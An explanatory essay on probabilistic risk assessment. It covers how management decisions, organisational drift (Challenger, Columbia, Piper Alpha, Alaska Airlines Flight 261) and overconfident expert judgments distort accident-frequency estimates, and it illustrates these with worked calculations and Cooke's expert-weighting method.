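Managers decide how often mechanics service the pumps, how much training the operators get, and whether the response to a worrying inspection can wait. Each decision can change the probabilities of many failures, but event trees and fault trees have no obvious place for such decisions.

The trees contain events such as a pump failing to start when it receives a signal. Analysts can estimate the probability of such an event by dividing failures by attempts. A decision to cut the maintenance staff, by contrast, may come years before the accident and contributes to it by raising the probabilities of other events throughout the tree. Murphy and Paté-Cornell (1996) observe in *The SAM Framework* that classical PRA focuses on the physical system and does not explicitly connect the performance of that system's components to the organisation.

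The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a crew had interrupted the emergency injection in 1977, later came close to a more serious accident. In late 2001 the NRC was preparing to order a shutdown by December because it suspected leaks from the nozzles in the reactor vessel's lid. The owner supplied more information and won a delay until February 2002. An inspection then found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten away about 70 pounds of steel (Ghosh and Apostolakis, 2005, *Organizational Contributions to Nuclear Power Plant Safety*). In places, only a thin stainless steel lining still held the pressure.

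Warning signs, such as air filters that kept clogging, had appeared for years. The owner's investigators named a weak focus on safety as a root cause, and noted that the bonus scheme for senior staff rewarded production more than safety. A PRA could include a leak through the lid as an initiating event, with a frequency taken from industry records, but it would have no branch for the bonus scheme or the decision to wait.

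### Is management already in the failure data?

One view is that the trees need no branch for management, because the failure rates already reflect it. If a plant's mechanics are careless, its pumps fail more often, and those failures enter the records that analysts use. Ghosh and Apostolakis describe a review of ten years of reports on containment spray pumps that attributed 75% of the events to organisational factors, such as weak procedures or training. A failure rate calculated from those reports would include all the events, even if the trees left out their organisational causes.

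The opposing view accepts that each rate may be right on average but objects to multiplying them, because a badly run plant may have worse pumps, worse procedures and worse-trained crews all at once. In one event that Ghosh and Apostolakis cite, there was strong evidence that a single organisational weakness, in how the plant set its priorities, had led to the failure of both a start-up boiler and a steam valve. PRAs typically do not model failures with a shared cause in such different equipment.

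In the two-pump plant, each pump failed with a probability of 0.01, and the operators failed to restore cooling with a probability of 0.1. Suppose that these figures are averages over ten plants, nine of them well run and one badly run:

| | Each pump fails | Operators fail | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine well-run plants | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.000000125 |
| The badly run plant | 0.055 | 0.55 | 0.000166 |
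| Average of the ten | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0000168 |

The last column comes from the same multiplication as before, which for the badly run plant is 0.1 × 0.055 × 0.055 × 0.55. The average accident frequency is about 17 times the original estimate of one in a million, although the average inputs have not changed. This is because when probabilities rise and fall together, the average of their product is larger than the product of their averages. The badly run plant is 11 times worse on each of three inputs, so its accident frequency is 11³, or 1,331, times that of any other plant, and it accounts for more than 99% of the fleet's risk.

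An analyst using ordinary common-cause statistics would find part of this. Across the fleet, both pumps would fail together 3.25 times as often as they would if they failed independently, and an analyst who corrected for that would estimate 3.25 accidents in a million years. The remaining factor of five comes from the link between the pumps and the crew, which a beta factor for pumps does not cover.

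Using each plant's own records also helps. If mechanics tested every pump monthly, a pump at the badly run plant would fail about every year and a half, compared with every 17 years elsewhere, and somebody should notice the difference. But disturbances in which both pumps failed would occur there only about once in 3,300 years, so staff would not learn from experience that the crew fails more than half the time. An analyst who combined the plant's true pump figures with the average operator figure would still underestimate its risk by a factor of 5.5.

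The factor of 17 also depends on the tenth plant being dramatically worse than the others. With the same average inputs, smaller differences have much smaller effects:

| Badly run plant's failure probabilities, compared with the others' | True average accident frequency, compared with the estimate |
|---|---|
| 2 times as high | 1.3 times as high |
| 3 times | 2.1 times |
| 5 times | 4.9 times |
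| 11 times | 17 times |

So the size of the error depends on how much plants differ and on whether bad equipment and bad crews occur together. Ghosh and Apostolakis mention an earlier study that gives some evidence that plants differ. It found that maintenance practices explained a significant part of the gap between PRAs based on a plant's own data and PRAs based on industry averages. It is harder to establish whether the plants with the worst pumps also have the worst crews, and the calculation depends on that just as much.

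### Piper Alpha

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, argued in *Organizational Aspects of Engineering System Safety* (1990) that organisational errors are often at the root of failures in critical systems. Engineers still tend to look for technical solutions, partly because of the way they analyse risk.

In July 1988 a fire on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. Paté-Cornell's *Learning from the Piper Alpha accident* traces the accident backward in three stages. The first uses the framework of a PRA to set out the physical events that made up the accident. The second identifies the decisions and actions that made each event more likely, and the third looks for the origins of those decisions in the organisation.

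The most likely explanation of the first explosion illustrates the three stages. Gas condensate leaked from a pump's pipework where mechanics had removed a safety valve for maintenance. It leaked because the night crew started that pump after another one had stopped. The crew did so because the platform's work permit system had left them unaware that the valve was missing.

Paté-Cornell concluded that the fire resulted from an accumulation of errors and questionable decisions, most of them rooted in the organisation's structure, procedures and culture. A companion paper, *Risk analysis and risk management for offshore platforms*, developed an explicit PRA model and considered remedies ranging from extra backup equipment to changes in maintenance procedures. An analyst who considered only the physical events would probably not have proposed the procedural changes.

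Because this work came after the accident, it cannot show that an earlier PRA underestimated the risk. Paté-Cornell also knew which of the platform's many decisions had turned out to matter. Other platforms may have had equally poor handovers between shifts and never caught fire. The analysis convincingly explains how management can cause an accident, but one accident is not enough to estimate how much poor management raises the frequency of accidents.

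### The Shuttle's heat tiles

Paté-Cornell's study of the Space Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles came twelve years before the accident that made it famous. After the loss of Challenger in 1986, NASA asked Paté-Cornell to analyse the risk from a part of the Shuttle. According to *Stanford scholar looks at risk and reality* (Ruvinsky, 2003), Paté-Cornell assumed that NASA would deal thoroughly with the seals that had just failed, and chose the tiles hoping to prevent the next accident. Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck, then a graduate student, delivered their report in December 1990.

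They later published the analysis as *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* (1994). They divided the orbiter's surface into zones and estimated four probabilities for each:

- a tile comes off, because of a weak bond or a hit by debris
- neighbouring tiles follow it
- heat burns through the exposed patch, given its final size
- a vital system under the skin fails as a result

They found that 15% of the tiles carried about 85% of the risk, so a tile in that group carried, on average, about 32 times the risk of a tile outside it. Some of the most critical tiles were not in the hottest areas, so a maintenance crew that prioritized tiles by temperature alone would have missed them.

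Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck recommended that NASA inspect the bonds of the riskiest tiles and reinforce the insulation on the external tank and boosters, which could break off at launch and hit the tiles. They calculated that such improvements could cut the probability of a tile-related accident by about 70%. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) attributes about 10% of the Shuttle's total risk to the tiles, so the changes could have lowered the total by about 7%.

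The 70% measures how much of the tile risk a particular set of changes could remove. This is close to measuring the share due to management, but strengthening the insulation was partly an engineering job. The figure is also based on little flight experience. Only two tiles had failed in flight, one because of a weak bond and the other because debris hit it, and neither loss damaged the orbiter's skin.

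The debris had probably come from the external tank's insulation. NASA managed the tank at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama and the tiles at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Paté-Cornell and Dillon argue that analysts need to start from the whole system to find links like this one between the tank and the tiles. Both managers and a team that studied only the tiles could easily treat falling insulation as another group's responsibility.

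In February 2003, Columbia broke up on re-entry after foam from the tank had struck a panel on the leading edge of its wing. The study had identified the source of the damage, but its calculation covered the tiles, a different part of the heat shield. Paté-Cornell told Ruvinsky that the work was a risk analysis and not a prediction. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board held in *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

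### Building the organisation into the model

The System-Action-Management framework, or SAM, turns the three stages of the Piper Alpha analysis into a calculation. Analysts start with an ordinary PRA of the physical system, add the decisions and actions that affect its probabilities, and then add the management factors that affect those decisions. For a single component, the calculation is:

P(failure, given the management) = sum over actions of P(failure, given the action) × P(action, given the management)

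Suppose that a pump in the two-pump plant fails with probability 0.005 if mechanics test it after maintenance and 0.105 if they don't. If managers leave enough time for the work, mechanics always test the pump, so its failure probability is 0.005. If managers rush the work, mechanics test it half the time, and the probability is 0.5 × 0.005 + 0.5 × 0.105 = 0.055. These are the same figures as for the well-run and badly run plants, but the model now includes a cause for the difference. Because the manager's schedule applies to both pumps, the model also links their failures.

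It is hard to find out how often rushed mechanics skip the test. *Human and management factors in probabilistic risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell and Murphy, 1996) reviews three uses of SAM, on Piper Alpha, the Shuttle tiles and the risks to patients under anaesthesia. It describes the links between the layers as "coarsely quantified", using statistics where they existed but most often expert opinion. The three studies found common problems, including the influence of informal rewards and the shortcuts people take when resources are short. Those findings could help a manager even if the probabilities were wrong.

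*The work process analysis model (WPAM)* (Davoudian, Wu and Apostolakis, 1994) starts from the routines of a nuclear plant. It recalculates the probabilities of the minimal cut sets in a probabilistic risk assessment, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the accident. For each failure in a combination, the analyst records the work process, the type of failure, the group of workers involved and the piece of equipment. The more two failures have in common, the more strongly the model links them.

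Each link has a correlation, which is 1 for two human actions of the same type, 0.5 for two human actions of different types, 0.1 for a human action and a hardware problem, and 0.01 for two unrelated hardware problems. Experts also supplied weights for organisational factors such as communication and training. In a case study with preliminary estimates, including these links doubled the calculated core damage frequency. In the ten-plant example, a doubling corresponds to one plant in ten having failure probabilities about three times as high as the others'. Nobody had measured the correlations, however, so the doubling mostly reflects the experts' assumptions.

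Later researchers have built hybrid causal models, which keep event trees and fault trees for the equipment but connect them to a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors that influence it. For example, the operators' error rate might depend on their training, which might depend on the budget and staff turnover. Some versions also simulate how the organisation changes over time.

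The amount of data such a network needs grows quickly with the number of influences on each factor. If a factor has five influences and each can be good or bad, the analyst needs 2⁵ = 32 probabilities for that factor alone. Researchers have taken starting values from published studies, industry reports and regulatory standards, then adjusted them using records of past events. Those records contain many maintenance errors but hardly any core damage, so researchers can test the network's lower links much better than its final estimate for core damage.

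### Why regulators assess management separately

In 2005, Ghosh and Apostolakis concluded that methods for including organisational factors in risk estimates were neither well developed nor well tested, and that specialists disagreed on which to use. An exploratory model sponsored by the Electric Power Research Institute had reproduced the relationships that earlier experts had assumed, but plants did not collect the data needed to check the model. A regulator who required one of these methods would be putting unverified judgments into an estimate that plant owners could dispute.

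Regulators have therefore usually dealt with management outside the PRA. After the Davis-Besse incident, the NRC refused to let the plant restart until its owner showed that its programmes for finding and correcting problems were adequate. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends teams to review plants' safety culture. This approach lets inspectors act on a weakness without knowing how much it adds to the accident frequency. But the published frequency may not change when a plant fails an inspection.

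Another objection is that the share of risk due to management depends on arbitrary definitions. *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, an appendix published by the National Academies Press, considers a platform destroyed by a wave of a size expected once in 500 years. One could blame bad luck or designers who allowed too small a safety margin. According to the appendix, calculating the effect of human errors on the total risk is somewhat arbitrary and of little use beyond showing that such errors are worth reducing.

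Analysts reviewing events at American plants identified 270 human errors in 37 events and classed only 4% of them as errors of management and supervision. Yet Ghosh and Apostolakis write that organisational weaknesses contributed to every event. How large a part management appears to play therefore depends on how its failures are defined.

The tile study suggests a way around this. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck could estimate the benefit of better inspections without deciding whether the technician, the manager or the glue caused a weak bond. Comparing the risk under two specific policies requires fewer definitions than dividing the blame for an accident. It still requires knowing how each policy changes the failure probabilities, which is mostly unknown for something as broad as a plant's safety culture.

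Defenders of organisational models can reply that leaving out the links is also an assumption, because it sets every correlation between the equipment and the crew to zero. This assumption is probably wrong, and it makes the estimate too low for a sequence like the one in the two-pump plant. Analysts could at least publish the total under several assumed correlations, as they already do for other uncertain parts of a model. Researchers could also test the models without waiting for accidents, by scoring each plant's organisation in advance and checking whether the scores predict which plants have both unreliable equipment and crews that perform poorly in the simulator.

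Even a successful test would apply only to the organisation as it was when somebody scored it. Ghosh and Apostolakis note that a plant's management, structure and working processes can change, and that vigilance tends to rise after an incident and then fade.

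## Do systems drift away from what was assessed?

A PRA describes a plant as it was when analysts studied it, with a particular maintenance schedule, particular operating limits and particular procedures. If the owner later changes any of these, the published accident frequency may no longer apply, and the people who make the change may not realise it. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, called on analysts to state the preconditions of safe operation more explicitly and to explain them better to the organisation that runs the plant. (Norman Rasmussen, who led WASH-1400, was a different person.)

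### Testing the pumps less often

In the two-pump plant, each backup pump fails to start one time in a hundred. Suppose that all these failures come from faults that develop while the pump stands idle and stay hidden until the next test. If faults arise at a rate of λ per month and mechanics test the pump every T months, each fault goes unnoticed for about T/2 months on average. The chance of finding the pump broken at a random moment is then

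q ≈ λT/2

With monthly tests and a q of 0.01, λ is 0.02 per month, or about one fault every four years. If the owner saves money by testing every four months instead, q rises to 0.04. The accident frequency becomes 0.1 × 0.04 × 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.000016 per year, sixteen times the original, but the published figure remains one in a million until somebody redoes the calculation.

There would be little warning in the plant's records. Faults would arise as often as before, so mechanics would still find about one per pump every four years, but each would have gone unnoticed for longer. Both pumps would be broken at once for about 14 hours a year instead of 53 minutes, and nobody would know when it was happening.

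The increase is smaller under other assumptions. If half of the original failures came from the strain of starting, which testing does not affect, the accident frequency would rise about sixfold. If a tenth of pump failures had a shared cause, the accident frequency would start higher and rise about fivefold.

### Cost, effort and the edge of safety

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gives a general reason to expect such changes. Rasmussen pictures work as taking place inside three boundaries, beyond which lie financial failure, unacceptable workload and accidents. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move the work away from the financial and workload boundaries and towards the accident boundary.

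In a plant with several safeguards, weakening one usually has no visible effect because the others still work. Rasmussen therefore expects safeguards to decay over time wherever the pressure to save money dominates. His example is the ferry disaster at Zeebrugge, Belgium, where different people had added equipment to the ship, accepted overloaded trucks, let too many passengers aboard and put the crew under time pressure. Each was dealing with a local problem, and none could easily see how the others' decisions had affected the ship's safety.

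A drive to cut costs could therefore make both pumps and the crew worse at the same time, as at the badly run plant in the ten-plant example. But Rasmussen's account predicts the direction of drift, not its speed, and its evidence comes largely from disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl. Companies that moved towards the boundary and then stopped do not appear in accident reports. Systems can also improve. Wheatley and colleagues estimate that the accident frequency at American reactors fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island.

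### Challenger's O-rings

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan compares the two Space Shuttle accidents and finds the same process behind both. In this process, which Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance, an organisation comes to accept departures from its own safety standards as normal.

Each of the Shuttle's booster rockets consisted of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings in each joint to hold in the hot gas. The designers did not expect the gas to touch the rings. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, a test in 1977 showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure, although Thiokol, the manufacturer, had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable.

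NASA nevertheless classified the joint in 1980 as having a backup, meaning that the second ring would hold if the first failed. It withdrew that classification in December 1982, after further tests. The Shuttle's rules required a backup, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers continued to believe the second ring would work in nearly all cases.

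Hot gas had already damaged a ring on the second flight, in 1981. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that the gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. NASA accepted further erosion because of that margin. Then, on a flight in April 1985, a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. The calculation had assumed that the ring would seal, but this one never did. NASA's booster manager imposed a formal launch constraint and then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

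One of the safety checks, a leak test, was making the damage more common. Technicians tested the joints with compressed air, which could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings. As they raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. NASA and Thiokol knew of the connection but kept the higher pressure because at lower pressures the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing.

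On 28 January 1986, Challenger took off with its booster joints at about 31°F. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F, and on that flight hot gas got past the first O-ring in two of the joints between booster segments. On Challenger, gas escaped from a joint and ruptured the external fuel tank.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, objected in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* to how managers had reasoned from earlier flights. They had claimed a "safety factor of three" because erosion had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed. He pointed out that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that the design had failed. The earlier successes were also weak evidence of safety, because a vehicle with a one in 20 chance of being lost on each flight would still complete 24 flights in a row 29% of the time.

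### Columbia's foam

NASA originally required that the external tank shed no debris that could endanger the Shuttle, and it specified a heat shield that could withstand only tiny impacts. On the first flight, debris damaged so many tiles that NASA had to replace more than 300. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA then came to treat foam from the tank as a routine repair job instead of a serious danger.

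In 1983 a 19-by-12-inch piece of foam came off the left bipod ramp, a foam block near the struts that joined the tank to the orbiter. NASA recorded an anomaly, which it had to resolve before the next launch, and closed the case by repairing the tiles. By 1990 staff were calling foam loss a "turnaround" issue, meaning that it affected the work between flights. In 1992 one NASA office called it an accepted risk, while another said it was not a safety issue.

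When the ramp shed another large piece in October 2002, managers did not record an anomaly. They asked for a study of the cause but let its deadline slip until after the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's last.

Officials justified flying by noting that foam had never dangerously damaged the Shuttle in 112 flights. But by their own count, only three of those flights had lost foam from the ramp. If one in five such losses destroyed the vehicle, there would still be a 51% chance of surviving three in a row. NASA's safety office also put the chance of the ramp staying intact on the next flight at 99%. It had counted only flights since an earlier known loss, and treated flights without usable photographs as having lost no foam. The Board found seven losses in 72 flights with good images, a loss rate of about 10%.

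Vaughan argues that none of this looked reckless to people inside NASA. Many parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission, and a flight without damage often followed one with damage, which suggested the latest repair had worked. NASA did stop flying for problems it saw as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. Senior reviewers knew about the O-rings and the foam but relied on the project engineers' own analysis of the danger.

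The two cases are better evidence that NASA's standards drifted than that the Shuttle itself changed. The leak test made O-ring damage more common, but O-ring damage and foam shedding had both been hazards from the beginning, and the Board found that foam shedding had stayed roughly constant over the Shuttle's life. A PRA that assumed the design requirements were met would therefore have been wrong on the first flight. Normalization explains why years of damage did not lead NASA to correct its view of the risk.

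### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

The equipment itself can deteriorate, as it did on an Alaska Airlines MD-83 that dived into the Pacific off California on 31 January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003) attributes the crash to the jackscrew, a long screw that turns inside a nut to tilt the horizontal part of the tail. The airline had not greased it enough, so the threads inside the nut wore down and sheared off, and the aircraft had no backup to prevent a catastrophe.

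Alaska Airlines once greased the jackscrew about every 500 flight hours, BTW Media reports. The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) puts the interval at 2,500 hours by the time of the crash. With the longer interval, one missed greasing would leave the screw without fresh grease for 5,000 hours instead of 1,000.

The airline had also lengthened the interval between "end play" checks, which measure the gap between the screw and the nut. According to AVM Magazine, a new jackscrew has a gap of less than 0.010 inches, and mechanics must replace it once the gap exceeds 0.040 inches. The first change made severe wear more likely, and the longer interval between checks made mechanics less likely to find it in time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had approved both changes. *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash*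 (The Seattle Times, 2002) reports the NTSB's finding that the FAA had repeatedly allowed such changes without good reason.

A long greasing interval was not enough on its own to cause the defects. Inspections after the crash found reportable defects on six of Alaska's 34 aircraft of this type. US Airways, which also greased every 2,500 hours, had none on its 62. If defects had been equally likely on all 96 aircraft, the chance of all six belonging to Alaska would have been about one in 700. The quality of the greasing probably differed between the airlines. This fits the NTSB's reasoning that the longer interval was dangerous because it left less margin for poor greasing.

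### How much can drift add to the risk?

Benjamin and colleagues attribute a rise of about 80% in the Shuttle's risk to NASA's switch away from Freon, for environmental reasons, in some of the tank's foam. This is a rare estimate of how much one change added to the risk of a whole system, though it was calculated with hindsight, using the retrospective model.

The details are also uncertain. Benjamin and colleagues date the increase to mission STS-88, while the Columbia Accident Investigation Board dates the new foam to the earlier STS-84 and says the first severe damage occurred on STS-87, in November 1997. On that flight, debris left 109 marks more than an inch across. NASA spent the next nine missions modifying the foam, and the Board thought this returned shedding to its earlier level. The change did not directly cause the Columbia accident, because workers still used the old method on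 the hand-sprayed ramp.

An 80% increase is much smaller than the errors a missing scenario can cause. Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk could also rise when NASA traded safety margin for performance, though the risk fell over the long run.

### Keeping the model up to date

One remedy is a "living" PRA, which analysts revise as the system changes. NASA treated its later Shuttle PRA this way, and after Columbia it added the new inspections, repairs and plans for crew rescue to the model. At the two-pump plant, an analyst who entered the new test interval would get an estimate of sixteen accidents per million years, and the owner could then decide whether the savings were worth the risk.

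This works for changes that somebody records. A living model of Alaska's jackscrews could have included both longer intervals, because the FAA had approved them on paper. It would not have shown that mechanics were applying too little grease unless analysts also used the wear measurements.

Analysts also need to revise a model when events contradict it. NASA had a process for redoing a hazard analysis after a design change, but not after an unexpected event. Its hazard report on debris therefore stayed the same after the foam loss of October 2002. Even a prompt revision may not help if the people making it already regard the problem as normal. The safety office's 99% estimate was newly calculated from flight data, but it understated the chance of another foam loss about tenfold.

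### Is drift visible only in hindsight?

After an accident, investigators know which of many small changes mattered, and when they look at those changes alone, the system seems to have been moving steadily towards disaster. Rasmussen himself warns that people hardly ever follow rules exactly, so an investigator can nearly always find a violation. Workers can even go on strike by obeying every rule. Departures from procedure before an accident are therefore weak evidence, by themselves, that the system had drifted.

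Some of the evidence existed beforehand. Ray objected to the O-ring joint more than eight years before the Challenger accident. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned in writing that a failed joint could kill the crew. The link between the leak test and the damage was known by 1984. But nobody had a reliable figure for how close the joint was to failing, or a way to tell this anomaly from the many that turned out to be harmless.

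Feynman found a similar loosening in the rules for the Shuttle's main engines. At first, two sample engines had to run for twice the permitted time without failure. Later NASA applied the rule to individual parts, then set the limit for one set of turbine blades at a running time by which a crack had already appeared. Finally it counted only broken blades, not cracked ones, as failures. Feynman acknowledged that the blades might be safe under the last rule, and engineers may have since fixed the cracking. The engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. Standards can loosen without an accident following, and researchers who study only accidents will miss such cases.

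People also loosen rules as part of ordinary adaptation, sometimes for good reasons. Rasmussen thinks that working close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding a large margin that erodes unpredictably. Telling drift from adaptation requires the original limit and the reason for it, a test of whether that reason still holds, and measurements of the equipment since the change. The change is drift if the only argument for the new limit is that nothing has gone wrong yet, or if people compare each result with the last one rather than with the original standard.

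At the two-pump plant, testing every four months would be a sound adaptation if better pumps now developed faults a quarter as often. Data from a hundred such plants could confirm this improvement within a year, because tests should find about 12 faults instead of the 48 expected at the old rate. A single plant would have to go more than six years without a fault to show with 95% confidence that its pumps had improved at all. To find out how common drift is, researchers would have to record such changes across many plants as owners make them, before anyone knows which plants will have accidents. They would then have to compare later failures at these plants with those at plants that kept the old rules.

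## How reliable were the expert judgments and failure data?

The failure rates that American PRAs used for ordinary reactor components have broadly agreed with operating experience. Expert judgments, which analysts rely on where there are few records, have been less reliable. Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, which can make the average risk look many times smaller than it is.

### What a 90% interval promises

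An analyst who needs the failure rate of a new kind of valve can't look it up, so the analyst asks valve experts. Because a single best guess wouldn't show how unsure the experts are, analysts often ask for three numbers: a median, which the true value is equally likely to be above or below, and the 5th and 95th percentiles, which enclose a 90% interval.

An expert is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often things turn out true, so 90% intervals should contain the true value nine times in ten. Testing this requires a set of intervals, because even a well-calibrated expert's interval will miss the true value one time in ten. If such an expert answers ten questions, there is a 7% chance that seven or fewer of the intervals contain the true value, and about a one in 600 chance that five or fewer do.

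When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value, it typically does so only about half the time, according to *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008). In that study, information technology professionals were about as overconfident as students.

The best evidence on scientists and engineers comes from a database of studies in which experts also answered questions with known answers. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, started the database with colleagues. Lin and Bier (2008) analysed about 5,000 of its 90% intervals in *A study of expert overconfidence*. They found that overconfidence varied significantly between studies, experts and questions, though much of the variation between questions may have been due to chance.

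The studies done since 2006 are better funded, better documented and more uniform in design than earlier ones. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) counts 49 of them, with 530 experts and 580 questions on subjects from volcanoes to air traffic controllers' errors. An earlier version, *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019), tests the calibration of 516 experts. A perfectly calibrated expert would fail the test 5% of the time, so if all of them had been perfectly calibrated, about 490 should have passed. Only 133 did. Not all the others were overconfident, because the test also fails people whose ranges are too wide or whose medians are consistently too high or too low.

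### Cooke's method

Cooke's remedy is to test the experts and give more weight to those who do well. Each expert answers the questions the analyst cares about, plus about ten calibration questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the calibration questions, but the analyst knows them or soon will.

An expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers into four bands. The truth should fall below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, between the 5th and the median 45% of the time, between the median and the 95th 45% of the time, and above the 95th 5% of the time. If N is the number of questions, pᵢ the expected share in each band and sᵢ the observed share, the analyst calculates

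D = 2N × sum over the four bands of sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The expert's accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would get a D at least as large by chance. The analyst reads this probability from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. On ten questions, an expert scores 0.83 if the true values fall in the four bands 1, 4, 4 and 1 times. The score drops to 0.014 if they fall in the bands 3, 2, 3 and 2 times, which means that half the expert's intervals miss the true value.

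If the analyst scored only accuracy, an expert could do well by giving enormous ranges. The true values could fall in the four intervals 0, 5, 5 and 0 times, and the expert would still score 0.55. So the analyst also calculates an information score, which measures how concentrated the expert's answers are compared with a flat distribution over the range that all the experts' answers cover. Doubling this score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% interval.

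An expert's weight is proportional to their accuracy score multiplied by their information score. Within a panel, accuracy scores usually differ by a factor of 10,000 or more and information scores by far less, so an expert can't gain much weight by giving narrow ranges that miss the true value. Experts below a minimum accuracy get no weight, and the analyst chooses the minimum that gives the panel's combined answer the best score.

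Finally, the analyst takes the weighted average of the experts' whole probability distributions. Averaging their percentiles is easier but can produce a range that every expert considers unlikely. If one expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11, the averaged interval runs from 5 to 6.

### Does the weighting help?

Experts who did well on the calibration questions may just have been lucky. To test this, Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, weighted experts by their performance on 80% of the questions and scored the combined judgments on the rest. They averaged the scores over every possible split, of which there are 45 when there are ten questions. Performance weighting scored better than equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 once later studies were added. If the two methods were equally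 good, the chance of performance weighting scoring better in at least 42 of 49 studies would be about one in 5.5 million.

Some experts seem to be consistently more accurate than others. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the answers among each panel's members a thousand times. If the differences between experts were due to luck, the real panel's average accuracy should have exceeded that of 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. According to the 2019 version of their paper, it did so in 20.

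Some earlier researchers found smaller gains or none. They typically removed one question, recalculated the weights and tested the result on the missing question. Colson and Cooke object that this method is biased, because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight for the test on that question.

However, performance weighting mostly makes the answers sharper, not better calibrated. On questions not used to set the weights, the average accuracy score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Equal weighting was also well calibrated on the full sets of questions, passing the 5% test in 32 of the 33 studies in Colson and Cooke's results, although they report elsewhere that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Averaging the distributions of overconfident people apparently removes much of their overconfidence,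 because their disagreements widen the combined range. A risk analyst mainly worried about too narrow a range could therefore do reasonably well with a simple average of the whole panel, while relying on one confident expert would be much more dangerous.

Combined estimates are also less accurate when experts give only their best guesses and not their uncertainty. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella, and the correct number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of their combined distribution was close to 200. Over 570 such predictions, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from combining distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error from combining them with weights based on each expert's performance.

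Cooke (2025) finds in *Wisdom or Madness* that agreement within an expert panel does not predict how well the panel performs.

All this evidence comes from questions whose answers could eventually be checked. A PRA often needs the frequency of an event that may not happen for thousands of years, and an expert who is well calibrated on salmonella counts may not be well calibrated on that. The test can therefore identify bad experts, but passing it doesn't show that an expert's estimates for such rare events are reliable.

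### What a wide range does to the average

Analysts commonly describe an uncertain frequency with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve. The median and the error factor (the 95th percentile divided by the median) then fix the mean:

σ = ln(error factor) / 1.645

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

For a median of one in a million per year, the results are:

| Error factor | Mean, per million years | Chance that the true frequency is above the mean |
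|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 37% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 24% |
| 30 | 8.5 | 15% |
| 100 | 50 | 8% |

The expected number of accidents depends on the mean, so two analysts who both publish a median of one in a million can differ fortyfold in the number of accidents they predict if one gives an error factor of 3 and the other gives 100. With an error factor of 100, about 88% of the mean comes from the top 5% of the distribution, which are values that the experts themselves think unlikely.

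Overconfidence makes the mean estimate too low, even when the median is right. Suppose an expert gives a median of 1 in a million and an error factor of 3, but intervals like this one contain the true value only half the time. The error factor should then be about 15, which raises the mean from 1.25 to 3.8 in a million. If the expert gave an error factor of 10, it should be about 270, and the mean would be about 340 in a million.

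That last figure shouldn't be taken literally. About three-quarters of it comes from the possibility that each plant has an accident more than once a century, which the operators of a large fleet would have noticed. Ruling out such high frequencies lowers the mean to about 80 in a million, still thirty times the expert's own figure.

An uncertain input also causes more error when a calculation uses it twice. At the two-pump plant, both pumps have the same failure rate, so a higher rate than expected affects both. If the rate has a mean of 0.01 and an error factor of 10, the average chance of losing both pumps is about 0.0007. Multiplying the two means gives 0.0001, about a seventh of that, even though the pumps fail independently at any given rate.

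### Were the failure rates too optimistic?

For American reactors, the evidence mostly contradicts critics who suspect that PRA analysts start from data that overstate the equipment's reliability. Siu and colleagues describe NRC studies that compared the component failure rates in PRAs of the 1990s with statistics from operating plants and found general agreement. They don't find this surprising, because analysts had derived the rates from operating experience. The expert estimates of initiating-event frequencies in early PRAs were too high, so they erred on the side of caution.

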